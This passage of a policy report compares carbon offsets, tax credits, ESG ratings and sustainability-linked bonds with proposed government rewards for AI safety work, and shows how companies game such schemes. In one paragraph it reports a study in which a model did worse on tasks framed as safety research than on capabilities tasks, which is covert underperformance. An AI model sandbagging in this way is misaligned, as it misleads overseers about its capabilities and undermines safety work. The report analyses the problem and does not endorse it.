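Officials can replace the developer's forecast with a standard baseline. California's programme compares the carbon stored in a forest with a regional average, so officials don't have to predict what the forest's owner would do. This stops developers from exaggerating a forecast, but *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley et al., 2022) found that they could still choose forests whose trees naturally store more carbon than the average. The owner could then earn credits without managing the forest differently. The paper estimates that 29% of the credits it examined, worth about $410m, reflected no real benefit.

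West and colleagues suggest updating the baseline with the deforestation observed in comparison areas, or having a government agency set a baseline for a whole region. Either method would have accounted for Brazil's falling deforestation. But good comparison areas may not exist, and a developer could deliberately damage one to make its own project look better.

The CDM also introduced lists of technologies that automatically counted as additional. This saved honest applicants time and money, but the board listed some technologies that no longer needed help, such as energy-saving light bulbs, even though many countries were already phasing out the old kind. Cames and colleagues point out that the board never drew up a list of technologies to exclude. Most of its reforms made approval easier for good projects without doing much to screen out bad ones.

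A programme could also discount the credits. If only 16% are real, it could issue one credit for about every six tonnes claimed. The total might then be right at first, but the discount would drive away the projects that need the payment. Suppose two projects each claim 100 tonnes at $10 a tonne. One would go ahead anyway, and the other needs $800 to break even. With full credits, each receives $1,000 and half the credits are real. If the programme halves the credits, each receives $500. The first project still applies because the payment is extra profit, but the second drops out, so none of the remaining credits are real.

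Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement set up a successor to the CDM. The rules governments agreed in Glasgow in 2021 require a project to go beyond what the law requires and to set its baseline below business as usual. The mechanism also cancels at least 2% of its credits to reduce total emissions. Countries that sell credits must adjust their own emissions accounts, so selling worthless credits would make a demanding climate target harder to reach. Cames and colleagues warned that a government with a weak target would have much less reason to care about the quality of its credits. Lower baselines should reduce exaggerated claims, but the applicant must still show that the project would not have happened without the credits. Governments also agreed in Glasgow to let in old CDM credits representing an estimated three billion tonnes.

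Cames and colleagues think the problem of whether a programme should pay for things the law requires has no solution. Refusing to pay gives governments a reason not to pass new laws, because their companies would lose the income, while paying means funding things that would have happened anyway.

### From forests to AI models

Paying a developer not to train a model would be much like paying a landowner not to clear a forest, because officials would have to estimate what the developer had planned to do. The developer would have to show that its training run would have gone ahead without the payment, which is the reverse of the CDM's requirement that a wind farm's developer show the project would not have gone ahead without credits.

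| CDM test | What a developer paid not to train would have to show | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Law | No law already prohibits the run | Public |
| Profit | The run was worth its cost | Mostly the developer, in its forecasts of revenue |
| Barriers | A shortage of chips, power or staff would not have stopped it | The developer and its suppliers |
| Common practice | Developers in a similar position were not delaying such runs anyway | Each rival, for its own plans |

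The developer could exaggerate what it would do without the payment. If it plans one large training run next year, it could announce two and offer to cancel the second for a fee. Officials could ask for chip orders and power contracts, but these would be weak evidence of a planned second run because the developer can use the same chips to serve customers.

A payment could also encourage the danger it is meant to reduce, as payments did with HFC-23. If a government paid developers for each dangerous ability they removed from their models, they would have less reason to avoid creating those abilities. The government would need to cap the payment or set a benchmark that developers could not influence.

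Leakage would probably be worse than in forestry. Rivals could hire the paused company's researchers, rent its spare chips and take its customers. A buffer pool would be little help if the company resumed early, because such a pool works like insurance, spreading the risk of separate losses over many projects. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and if one broke its promise, the others would have a strong reason to follow.

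Because there are so few companies, a government could spend months on a single developer, interviewing its staff and reading its board papers, whereas the CDM's board had to make several decisions a day. The amounts at stake might justify that effort. But each mistake would also matter more than misjudging one wind farm in a thousand, because officials who misjudge one of five leading developers may have wasted most of the budget.

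Officials would also find it very hard to tell afterwards whether the payment had worked. West and colleagues could compare a project with forests hundreds of kilometres away that it hardly affected. The natural comparison for one leading AI company is another, and these companies watch each other closely. If a paid company slowed down and its rivals then did the same, comparing them would show no effect, although the payment had slowed everyone. If the rivals sped up to take its customers, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. The common practice test would not work well either. Under the CDM's rule, if three of four developers already ran a safety test, running it would still not count as common practice for the fourth.

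The method that Calel and colleagues used on wind farms is more promising because it needs only one good comparison. Suppose a small developer hires outside testers without a reward. A larger developer under the same laws, with more customers to reassure and more money to spend, would probably have hired them without one too. Officials could also track the companies whose applications they reject. If these companies do the work anyway, the programme is probably paying others for work they would have done unpaid. Both checks suit testing and security work better than a pause, because few companies are likely to attempt a pause without payment and outsiders can barely observe one.

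Officials could also decide which types of safety work need paying for, instead of judging each company's intentions. The carbon offset projects most likely to be additional had almost no income except from selling credits. The nearest equivalent in AI is expensive security that few customers demand, such as protection against state hackers.

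## How do companies collect a reward without doing the work?

A company can usually collect a reward without doing the work or forging anything. It can pass a test that barely resembles normal operation, ignore a condition that nobody enforces, reclassify existing costs under a category that earns a larger reward, or submit a weak claim and hope that nobody reads it. Auditors and economists have documented all four methods in tax credits, and an AI safety credit would be vulnerable to each of them.

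### Tests that do not resemble normal use

In 2004 the United States created a tax credit for "refined coal", ordinary coal mixed with chemicals meant to make it burn more cleanly. A producer earned about $7 a ton if the coal cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by at least 20% and of either mercury or sulphur dioxide by at least 40%. Producers claimed about $8.9bn between 2010 and 2020, according to GAO's *Refined Coal Production Tax Credit* (2021).

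The IRS let producers demonstrate these reductions at a power plant or in a laboratory, and most used small test boilers, typically at one ten-thousandth of full scale or less. The producer specified how to treat and burn the coal, and the testing company did not verify that these conditions matched those at real plants. When producers asked the IRS to approve their methods, the agency often had no engineer available, so its reviewers largely accepted what the producers told them.

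Producers had a legitimate reason for testing this way. Many things that affect emissions change at once in a working power plant, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the coal. But statistical methods can separate out much of that effect. In *How Clean is “Refined Coal”?*, Prest and Krupnick (2019) used monthly records from 639 boilers, which burned more than 90% of the coal in the American power industry. The law required refined coal to cut nitrogen oxides by 20% and either mercury or sulphur dioxide by 40%. At boilers with pollution controls, it cut nitrogen oxides by 12.5%, mercury by 24.1% and sulphur dioxide by 2.3% on average. The shortfall in nitrogen oxides is the least certain of these results. Among the 78 boilers that had burned both kinds of coal, they could not rule out that refined coal met the 20% standard. Even if it did, on average it missed the 40% standard for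 both mercury and sulphur dioxide. In the 2020 journal version, they estimated that the subsidy cost more than seven times its benefits.

The producers may not have broken any rule, since the IRS had accepted laboratory tests. Prest and Krupnick say their results may not be enough to legally deny anyone the credit.

The original law required refining to raise the coal's market value by at least half, so a producer needed a customer willing to pay for the improvement. Hardly anyone claimed the credit until Congress dropped this requirement in 2008. Producers then typically sold the refined coal back to power plants at a discount of $0.75 to $2 a ton. The plants could generally meet pollution limits with the equipment they already had, so they had little reason to care whether the refined coal cut pollution.

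A safety test for AI could fail in the same way. A company might test its model with the strictest filters on, in short conversations and without access to other software. Customers might then run the model for hours at a time, with internet access and instructions of their own. The company would have passed the test honestly, but the result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in use. Outsiders would also find the gap harder to discover, because Prest and Krupnick could use emissions data that power plants report to the government, while the closest equivalent for AI is the companies' private logs of how customers use their models.

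### Conditions that nobody checks

Another American credit, Section 45Q of the tax code, pays companies to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. In the 2010s, companies claiming it needed a plan approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for monitoring the gas and verifying how much stayed underground. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (2020), which oversees the IRS, reported that ten taxpayers accounted for 99.9% of the value claimed since 2010. They had claimed $894m, or 87% of the total, without an approved plan.

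The government had paid without the evidence it had asked for, although the companies may have stored the gas and none of it may have escaped. The evidence was easy to look up, because the EPA publishes every approved plan on its website. But neither the IRS manual nor the instructions for the tax form told examiners to consult the EPA, and the two agencies had no agreement to share information about claims. Some companies knew that they needed a plan and claimed the tax credit anyway, according to an industry executive quoted by the Carbon Capture Coalition.

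The IRS later caught much of this, and by early 2020 it had disallowed about $531m of the improper claims. Since then the reward has grown and some of the checks have weakened. Companies most often use captured carbon dioxide to push more oil out of old wells. The credit for doing this with gas captured at a factory or power plant has risen from $10 a tonne in 2008 to as much as $85. GAO's *Carbon Capture Tax Credit* (2026) reports that companies using the gas this way generally no longer need a monitoring plan, because they can follow an industry standard instead. The EPA has proposed ending the programme through which companies submit monitoring plans, and staff cuts have delayed IRS audits, although the IRS says it can still audit high-risk claims.

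An AI credit could easily repeat the original mistake, because the tax authority would pay it while another body held the safety framework or the audit report. This method is also the easiest of the four to prevent, because only a few companies build the most capable models and officials could look up every certificate before paying.

Since 2021, companies that turn captured carbon into products such as fuel or concrete have had to get the IRS to approve their calculations before claiming a tax credit. By January 2026 the IRS had approved 26 initial requests and rejected 22, often because of mathematical errors, unsuitable comparisons or poor data. This delays companies, since a rejected applicant has to go to the back of the queue.

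### Old costs under a new heading

China offers a lower corporate tax rate to companies that spend enough on research. Under rules introduced in 2008, a qualifying company paid 15% instead of 25%, and the minimum research spending ranged from 3% of sales for large companies to 6% for small ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that an unusually large number of companies reported spending just above these minimums. These companies also reported unusually low administrative costs outside research, which suggests that some had relabeled ordinary office expenses as research.

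Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelling accounted for about 24% of the research spending that companies reported. The rest was real, and they found that real research made companies more productive. A programme can therefore pay for some useful work even when relabelling is common. Chen and colleagues also calculated that, in such cases, a reward for passing a spending threshold can be more cost-effective than an ordinary credit. One likely reason is that a company gains nothing by relabelling more once it has passed the threshold, whereas an ordinary credit rewards every relabelled dollar.

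The credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would combine the weaknesses of both designs, because it pays on all of a developer's safety spending once that spending exceeds the previous year's. A developer that had cut its safety budget slightly could still qualify by reclassifying a few engineers as safety staff, and each additional engineer it reclassified would increase the credit.

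### Safety research or product work?

Given enough time, Chinese tax inspectors could tell office rent from laboratory spending. Spending on AI safety is harder to classify because the same experiment can serve both safety and sales. For example, a coding assistant that follows instructions precisely is less likely to delete the wrong files, and customers will also pay more for it. The developer could truthfully describe the research behind it as either safety work or product development.

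The best-known example of safety work that also improves the product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on improving human feedback made up 39% of the papers, more than any other category. The study concludes that there is "no clear boundary" between safety and capabilities research.

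They also identified three kinds of safety research that companies had little incentive to pursue:

- deliberately training small models to deceive or misbehave, in order to study the problem;
- studying the risks that arise when AI systems interact;
- designing systems to be safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs.

The three neglected categories together accounted for three of the 80 papers, while human feedback, which is commercially useful, accounted for 31. If each paper had cost the same, a credit for all safety research would have paid about ten times as much for human feedback as for the three neglected categories combined. The count excludes unpublished work and is more than two years old, so the proportions may have changed, although the commercial incentive behind them is probably the same.

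A government could try to avoid arguments about categories by paying for better scores on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether such scores measure anything distinct from general ability. They combined many models' results on general ability tests into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, including a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could therefore raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a more capable model. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern. For example, more capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

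Even with a close correlation, a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, but the company would have made most of that improvement anyway to win customers. The models in the study are now old, and the pattern may differ for newer ones, though Arbel still described it in April 2026 as an obstacle to writing clear safety standards.

### Why spending is a poor measure of work

Even if everyone agreed on which projects were safety research, spending on them would be a poor measure of how much research took place. Computing power is one of the largest costs in AI, and a company that owns its chips decides what to charge its own teams for them. If a safety team uses a million hours of chip time, the company can report spending $2m at $2 an hour or $4m at $4 an hour. At a credit rate of 25%, the higher price earns the company an extra $500,000 for the same research.

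Shared costs give a company even more discretion over how much it claims. It might train a $100m model and use it both for safety experiments and in a product. It could reasonably attribute 5% of the cost to safety, or 30%, and with a 25% tax credit the difference would be worth $6.25m. An auditor could insist that the company use the same method every year, but could not easily prove which share was right.

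Spending may become an even less reliable measure of work as AI systems do more of the research. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that a model completed about 10% of graded items when the work was framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. A bill for computing time would not show this difference, because it records how long a model ran, not how much it finished.

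### Weak claims in large numbers

British companies can claim tax relief for many kinds of research. HMRC, the tax authority, estimates how many claims are wrong by inspecting a random sample in detail, which is more reliable than counting the cases officials catch. In 2021–22, error and fraud made up 17.6% of the relief, or about £1.3bn, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). About half of the claims from small and medium-sized companies were at least partly wrong, and 30% were entirely wrong.

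Outright fraud was much less common. In a sample from the year before, investigators found signs of it in fewer than 10% of claims. HMRC describes a fictional but typical case in which an agent persuades a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000, of which the agent takes £1,600. The owner may believe the claim is valid, and the agent has a strong incentive not to check closely.

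HMRC responded by raising the number of staff who check these claims from about 100 to more than 500. By 2023–24 they were checking 17% of claims, up from 10% a year earlier. Since August 2023 companies have had to submit details of their research with every claim. Previously, about half supplied nothing extra. HMRC also stopped most agents from receiving the money on a client's behalf. Claims from small and medium-sized companies fell by 23% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Hospitality and entertainment, where HMRC would not expect to find much research, were among the industries that cut back most.

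HMRC's latest estimate, in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), is that error and fraud made up 6.4% of the relief in 2023–24, or £493m. It projects 5.3% for each of the following two years. HMRC also changed how it estimates errors by large businesses, so the overall figures are not fully comparable. But the rate in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies fell from 25.8% to 11.1%, which is hard to explain without the tighter checks. The errors were still large enough that the head of the National Audit Office again qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts in 2026.

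Some of the burden of checking claims fell on honest companies. The average check took 246 days in 2023–24, and nearly a quarter ended with no change to the claim.

If thousands of software companies could claim an AI safety credit, tax agents would probably help them find "safety research" in ordinary debugging. A credit limited to the leading developers should have less of this problem. The British scheme used mainly by larger companies had an error rate of only 3.2% in 2023–24. But a low error rate could be misleading, because it counts only claims that break the rules. If the definition of safety research is broad enough to include ordinary product work, a company can lawfully claim for that work, and a random check won't count the claim as an error.

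### Would AI companies bother?

Three of these four cases required no elaborate scheme. The carbon storage companies left out a document, the Chinese companies moved costs from one column to another, and the British companies often just signed what an agent had prepared. The cases fit poorly with Arbel's argument that a modest credit would not justify an elaborate scheme or the risk to a company's reputation. A company's incentive depends on the size of the credit compared with the cost of claiming it. If a laboratory can earn $10m by paying accountants $200,000 to reclassify existing work, it has a good reason to do so, even if $10m is trivial compared with its research budget.

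Investors set up an elaborate scheme to claim the refined coal tax credit, though it paid only about $7 a ton. They formed partnerships that owned the refining equipment and typically bought coal from a power plant, treated it on site and sold it back at a loss. The equipment cost only $4m–6m to build, while claims averaged about $39m per tax return in 2019. Beneficiaries included Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and the drug maker Mylan, according to Inquirer's *US Congress launches probe into multibillion-dollar clean coal tax credit*. Like the leading AI companies, they were large businesses with other sources of income and reputations to protect.

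Reputation may restrain AI companies more than it restrained these investors. Journalists and former employees watch the leading AI laboratories closely, whereas even many well-informed observers of the power industry had never heard of the refined coal credit, according to an article in Resources, an environmental policy magazine. But American law generally keeps tax returns confidential, so outsiders might never learn which projects a laboratory had claimed as safety research. GAO could not publish the results of the refined coal audits for this reason.

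Arbel does not rely on reputation alone, and says the full tax proposal includes attestations and audits to separate safety work from capabilities work. An auditor could catch a company that had invented a project. It would be much harder to challenge a company that had done real work but defined safety too broadly in order to count it, because the dispute would be about what counts as safety and not about what the company did.

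## What happens when the reward depends on a rating or a self-chosen target?

A government could avoid judging companies' plans by rewarding any company that a rating agency grades highly, or by letting each company choose a safety target and paying it for meeting that target. Investors and lenders already do both with ESG performance. Their experience suggests that companies can often collect such rewards without breaking any rule, by selling off their worst activities or choosing easy terms.

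### Why ratings disagree

An ESG rating starts as a long list of indicators, such as how much water a company uses or how many employees leave each year. The agency gives each indicator a number, groups the numbers by topic and adds up the topics:

rating = sum of (weight of each topic × the company's score on that topic)

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) used a formula of this kind to reproduce the ratings of six leading agencies with 79–99% accuracy. They also compared the agencies' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Some companies that one agency placed in the top tenth scored below average with another. Different agencies' credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, have a correlation of 0.99.

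Agencies can differ in which topics they cover (scope), how they measure each topic, and how much weight they give it. For example, one might judge a company's labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 categories to separate these causes. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for 6%, so agreeing on weights would achieve very little, though it would be the easiest repair. Part of the measurement problem was a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company well on one topic tended to score it well on others.

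Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, so a company can't hire the most generous agency, as it might with credit ratings. But it gets a choice when a contract depends on a rating, because the contract has to name an agency. A government that accepted any recognised rating would give every applicant that choice. If it rewarded every company that at least one of six agencies placed in the top tenth, about 31% of companies would qualify. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of agencies has the average correlation of 0.54.

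Naming one official rating would end the choice, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a standard ESG rating because it would fix an imperfect measure in place and companies would learn to manipulate it. They think current ratings contain useful information, though they find it mainly in the link between ratings and share prices.

ESG ratings give companies some credit for having policies and publishing reports. Of the 709 indicators, 12 concern greenhouse gas emissions, while 34 concern environmental policies, greenhouse gas policies, environmental reporting and overall reporting quality. Two agencies also give credit for joining the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge. A company can therefore raise its score without changing its emissions, though these counts don't show how much each indicator affects the final rating, and a company with a detailed policy may well behave better than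 one without.

### Selling the dirty plants

A company can also improve its rating by selling whatever lowers it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the EPA. Pollution at the sold plants did not fall relative to plants that were not sold. The buyers and sellers did not clean up their other plants either, so their total pollution stayed about the same.

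Companies were more likely to sell their dirtiest plants. An environmental incident, such as a fine or public criticism, nearly doubled the chance that a company would sell a given plant. The buyers faced less pressure because they were more often privately owned and less often covered by ESG ratings. Many already supplied the seller, bought from it or shared a joint venture with it, so the seller could probably keep using what the plant produced.

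After these deals, the sellers' ESG scores rose by about 22% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary between companies), and their environmental scores rose by 27% of a standard deviation. The sellers also talked more about their environmental policies in calls with investors. Their chance of facing an EPA enforcement action fell by 4–8 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 7.4%. Companies that sold clean plants saw none of these changes, so selling assets in general is unlikely to explain them.

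The rating agencies may have been right about the sellers, which did own less pollution than before. Part of the fall in enforcement was inevitable, since the EPA is unlikely to fine a company for what happens at a plant it no longer owns. But a government that had paid for the higher ratings would have bought no reduction in pollution. This is leakage, like logging that moves from a protected forest to an unprotected one. Duchin and colleagues suggest that regulators and rating agencies also count the pollution of a company's suppliers and partners. They add that pressure to sell could eventually lower the price of dirty plants and discourage companies from building them, though they found no evidence of this in their data.

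### Bonds with a penalty

A sustainability-linked bond ties a company's borrowing costs to a target the company chose. The company can spend the money however it likes, but it usually has to pay investors a higher interest rate, known as a step-up, if it misses the target.

In November 2020 the cement maker Holcim borrowed €850m until 2031 at an interest rate of 0.5%. The rate will rise by 0.75 percentage points if Holcim fails to cut its emissions to 475kg of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement material by 2030. The increase would cost Holcim about €6.4m a year, but the test comes so near the end of the loan that Holcim might pay it only once. If the test had been in 2025 and the higher rate had applied for six years, the penalty would have been about €38m.

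Investors may also accept a lower interest rate at the start because they like the label. Spread over the life of the bond, €6.4m equals about 0.07 percentage points a year. If the label lowered Holcim's interest rate by more than that, the company would save money overall even if it missed the target.

Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, compared 145 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. The linked bonds paid 0.09 percentage points less interest on average. This saved the typical company $7.1m, while missing its target would lose it at most $4.1m, so it would gain $3m even if it did nothing to meet it. Bonds with larger penalties did not get a larger discount. A company's first linked bond got the largest discount, which suggests that investors were paying more for the announcement than for the terms.

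The discount may not have lasted. It averaged 0.31 points in 2021, but Kölbel and Lambillon found no significant discount in the first half of 2022. The overall average of 0.09 points became statistically significant only after they adjusted for differences in credit risk and interest rates, which raised it to 0.215. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) used later trading prices and found a difference of only 0.01–0.02 points.

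Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022) object in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* that a discount can be fair, because investors who expect a company to miss its target also expect to receive the step-up, and so will accept a lower initial rate. To test for this, they calculated what each bond would be worth if the company were certain to pay the step-up, and found that 36% of bonds sold for more than that. Their objection therefore doesn't explain every discount, since companies gained on those bonds whether or not they met their targets.

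### Late tests and early repayment

A company that expects to miss its target can reduce the penalty by setting a late test date. In *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022) examined 208 bonds issued by the end of 2021. On average, the test came 57% of the way through the bond's life when the company faced a penalty for failing, but 36% of the way through when it would receive a lower interest rate for succeeding.

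Larger penalties also came with later tests. This may be innocent, because ambitious targets can take longer to reach and may justify larger penalties. Tests came sooner when success earned a reward, which is harder to explain innocently. Companies with high carbon emissions were also more likely to choose late test dates.

A company can avoid the penalty by repaying the bond before the test. About 65% of the bonds allowed early repayment, but many of these required the company to pay investors all the interest they would have received, which removes the advantage. Only 19% had terms that could help a company escape the penalty. Fewer than half of those with a step-up had an extra charge for repaying while the target was unmet, and the average charge was about half the average step-up. The company would also pay this charge only once, but the step-up every year. The aluminium maker Constellium,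 for example, can repay its bond early without any such charge. The bonds were too new for Ul Haq and Doumbia to see how many companies would repay early to avoid the penalty.

Issuers sometimes do pay the penalties. The Italian energy company Enel had to pay more on some of its bonds, according to GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds*. In *Jakob Thomä… in defence of sustainability-linked bonds*, Thomä argues that missed targets are a good sign because they show that at least some targets were hard to meet.

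There is also evidence of real change. Berrada and colleagues found that companies cut their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) about seven percentage points a year faster after issuing a linked bond, compared with companies that had not. This is a large effect, since the average company was cutting its carbon intensity by about 6% a year. The bonds may not have caused all of it, because companies that already plan to cut emissions have the most to gain from promising to do so. A company could also lower its carbon intensity by selling a dirty plant.

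### Loans and bonuses

Banks offer sustainability-linked loans on similar terms, but often with less public information about the targets. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found that borrowers started with good ESG records whether they disclosed their loan terms in detail or disclosed little. Those that disclosed in detail kept up their records, but the performance of those that disclosed little deteriorated significantly after they got the loan. Neither result suggests that the loans improved companies' ESG performance. The open borrowers were mostly advertising what they already did, so a public subsidy for their loans would have had low additionality.

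*Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023) likewise found no improvement in borrowers' ESG performance. The lenders benefited by attracting more deposits after making such loans.

Some of the targets were weak or missing. Turner reported in *Banks draw ire as sustainability-linked loan given with zero KPIs* that a group of banks lent the equivalent of £1.1bn as a sustainability-linked loan without any targets, on the understanding that the borrower would add some within a year. SDA Bocconi, an Italian business school, describes a study of 3,859 large loans made between 2018 and 2022, in which only 22.5% of the sustainability-linked ones had genuine environmental targets. It reports that the quality of the targets mattered more for environmental results than the loan's label.

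The choice between a specific target and a general rating may also indicate how risky a company is. *Issuance and Design of Sustainability-Linked Loans* links higher ESG risk among borrowers to contracts that use an overall ESG score instead of a specific measure such as carbon emissions. An overall score lets a company make up for a serious problem in one area by doing well in others.

Executives' bonuses can create the same difficulty inside a company. Berg and colleagues warn that a chief executive whose pay depends on one ESG rating may concentrate on what that agency measures and neglect other problems. The board could use a specific target instead, but it would have to choose one the executives might miss, and both the board and the executives look better if the target is met.

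### Public money for a safety grade

The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest thing the AI industry has to an ESG rating. Suppose a government paid $50m to every company with a grade of C+ or better. The index gives each company a score in six areas and averages them. OpenAI's average in July 2026 was 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Raising its score in one area by 0.12 would close the gap. If five experts graded that area, one of them could raise the score that much by changing a B- to a B+.

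Some of the easiest points to earn are probably in information sharing, one of the six areas, where companies can get credit for signing voluntary pledges, endorsing a public statement on superintelligence and answering the institute's own questionnaire. Other parts of the index measure conduct more directly, such as how models perform in safety tests and how companies respond to serious incidents.

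A company's conduct can also contradict its written policy. Two of the index's three indicators on whistleblowing cover the company's policy, and the third covers how it treats people who speak up. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the institute says Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. A payment based on the two policy indicators would have rewarded Meta for its policy despite that conduct.

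The institute accepts that it can't verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety from one that discloses little. For example, xAI did not answer the 2026 questionnaire, and its grade fell from a D to an F. The experts had more serious complaints too, including that they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But if xAI had such a team and hadn't disclosed it, its grade might have been the same.

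The index is weakest on the protection of model weights against state hackers, where a payment might do the most good. The institute cannot assess spending on this protection because companies rarely disclose it. If a company moved money from security to better publications, its grade would probably rise.

A government could make the grades more predictable by telling the experts exactly how to weight the evidence. But if AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, most of the disagreement among the experts would remain, because it would come from how they measure safety and which topics they include.

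### Paying companies to follow their own frameworks

Paying a company to follow its own safety framework would be like buying a sustainability-linked bond, because the company would choose the target and decide how to test whether it had been met. Unless the contract said otherwise, the company could also change either one later.

When a company chooses its own target, the simplest way to collect the reward is to choose an easy one. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that xAI's framework has no procedure linking a breach of its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. xAI could therefore release a model that crossed a threshold and still be following its framework. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, so an auditor asked only whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure would have to accept a decision to overrule.

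Late tests would be hard to avoid because nobody knows when a model will reach a danger threshold. Suppose a government pays a company $10m a year for five years to promise to pause at the threshold. A model reaches it in the fifth year, and the company doesn't pause. If the company loses only that year's payment, it keeps $40m despite breaking the promise the first time it applied. A bond has the same weakness if its target is tested near the end of its term.

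A company can do the equivalent of repaying early by rewriting its framework before it binds, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. This doesn't require bad faith. But the companies most likely to withdraw are those whose promises have become hard to keep, and they are the ones whose behaviour the payment would have changed. Those that stay in the programme would mostly be companies that can keep their promises easily.

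### Moving risky work elsewhere

A developer could also copy the owners of the polluting plants. It might let a partner train its riskiest model, or transfer a controversial product to a joint venture that no index covers. The Future of Life Institute grades only nine companies, so the developer would have plenty of ungraded partners to choose from. Its record would improve, and it could still buy access to the model.

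This would be easier than selling a factory. Only one company at a time can run a chemical plant, but a developer can give a partner a copy of a model and keep the original for research. A subsidiary could rent computing power within days, whereas the buyer of a plant takes over a fixed site that the EPA already monitors. But training the most capable models takes so much computing power and so many skilled staff that few partners could do it unnoticed.

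The terms of a payment could cover every model that a company trains, funds or uses, whoever owns it, as Duchin and colleagues would count pollution at suppliers. The company would then have less to gain from moving work to a partner. But the government would need access to the partner's records, and a partner outside the country might refuse.

### Is prestige harder to game?

Arbel claims that prestige is harder to game than a tax credit, and gives the example of the Baldrige award, an American prize for quality that carries no money. An official analysis estimated that its benefits were about 820 times its costs, mainly because companies improved how they worked while trying to win. This is good evidence that companies respond to prestige, but it doesn't show that they have to earn it honestly.

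The companies that sold polluting plants got higher ratings afterward without fabricating anything. Investors rewarded them too. When a company announced a sale, its share price did 3–4 percentage points better if the plant was among the dirtiest than if it was among the cleanest. Companies that issued their first linked bond also benefited before anyone knew whether they would meet the target.

Companies may not lose much prestige when they fail, either. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) cites research showing that markets reacted little when companies missed their own carbon targets, and other research that found many American companies misstated their emissions. If the public notices promises more than results, a company can gain a good reputation by promising a lot.

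Arbel's claim is stronger for a specific technical achievement. If a laboratory publishes a new way to detect deception in models, rivals can try it and see whether it works, so it would be hard to win a medal for the method through publicity alone. But Arbel's proposed safety charter would reward "safety leadership" across a whole company, which rivals can't test with an experiment. A laboratory could deserve a medal for its detection method and still be careless with the models it sells.

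## Have governments changed companies' conduct by rewarding volunteers?

American regulators have run dozens of programmes that reward companies, usually with public praise and fewer inspections, for promising to do more than the law requires. These are the closest precedents for rewarding an AI company's self-restraint. The best-known programmes mostly attracted companies that already behaved reasonably well, and there is little evidence that joining changed their conduct.

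### Performance Track

The EPA launched Performance Track in 2000 and called it its flagship voluntary programme. A factory or other site had to meet four conditions to join:

- It needed a system for managing its effects on the environment. From 2004 an independent auditor had to assess the system.
- It could have no conviction for an environmental crime in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three.
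- It had to show two past improvements and make four measurable promises that went beyond the law.
- It had to keep local residents informed and respond to their concerns.

Each site chose its own promises, and the EPA said only that they should be "significant". Officials judged applications without visiting the sites and admitted 75% of applicants. They made about 250 visits over the programme's life, enough to cover less than a third of the members.

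Members could fly a Performance Track flag, use the logo and meet senior officials. The EPA also made them a low priority for routine inspections, accepted less frequent reports on some air pollution, and let large producers of hazardous waste store it for two or three times as long as usual. 783 sites joined, and 547 were members when the programme ended. Five organisations held 142 of those 547 memberships (Coglianese and Nash 2014, *Performance Track's Postmortem*). The US Postal Service had the most, with 37.

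The EPA reported large benefits from the programme, including 2.87bn gallons of water saved, but it added up members' reported improvements without estimating what they would have done anyway. Coglianese and Nash, in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, describe interviews in which managers said joining was easy because they already did most of what the programme required.

The EPA also said that members were the best performers in their industries, but it couldn't know this, because it collected no comparable information from sites that had not applied. In 2007 its inspector general compared a sample of members with their industry averages. It found that 22 of 27 members released less toxic pollution than average, but 13 of 35 had more trouble than average complying with the law. Only two of 30 had kept all their promises. The EPA replied that the promises were deliberately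 ambitious and that members had kept more than half of them. That is a reasonable defence of the missed targets, but it doesn't show that members kept the other promises because of the programme.

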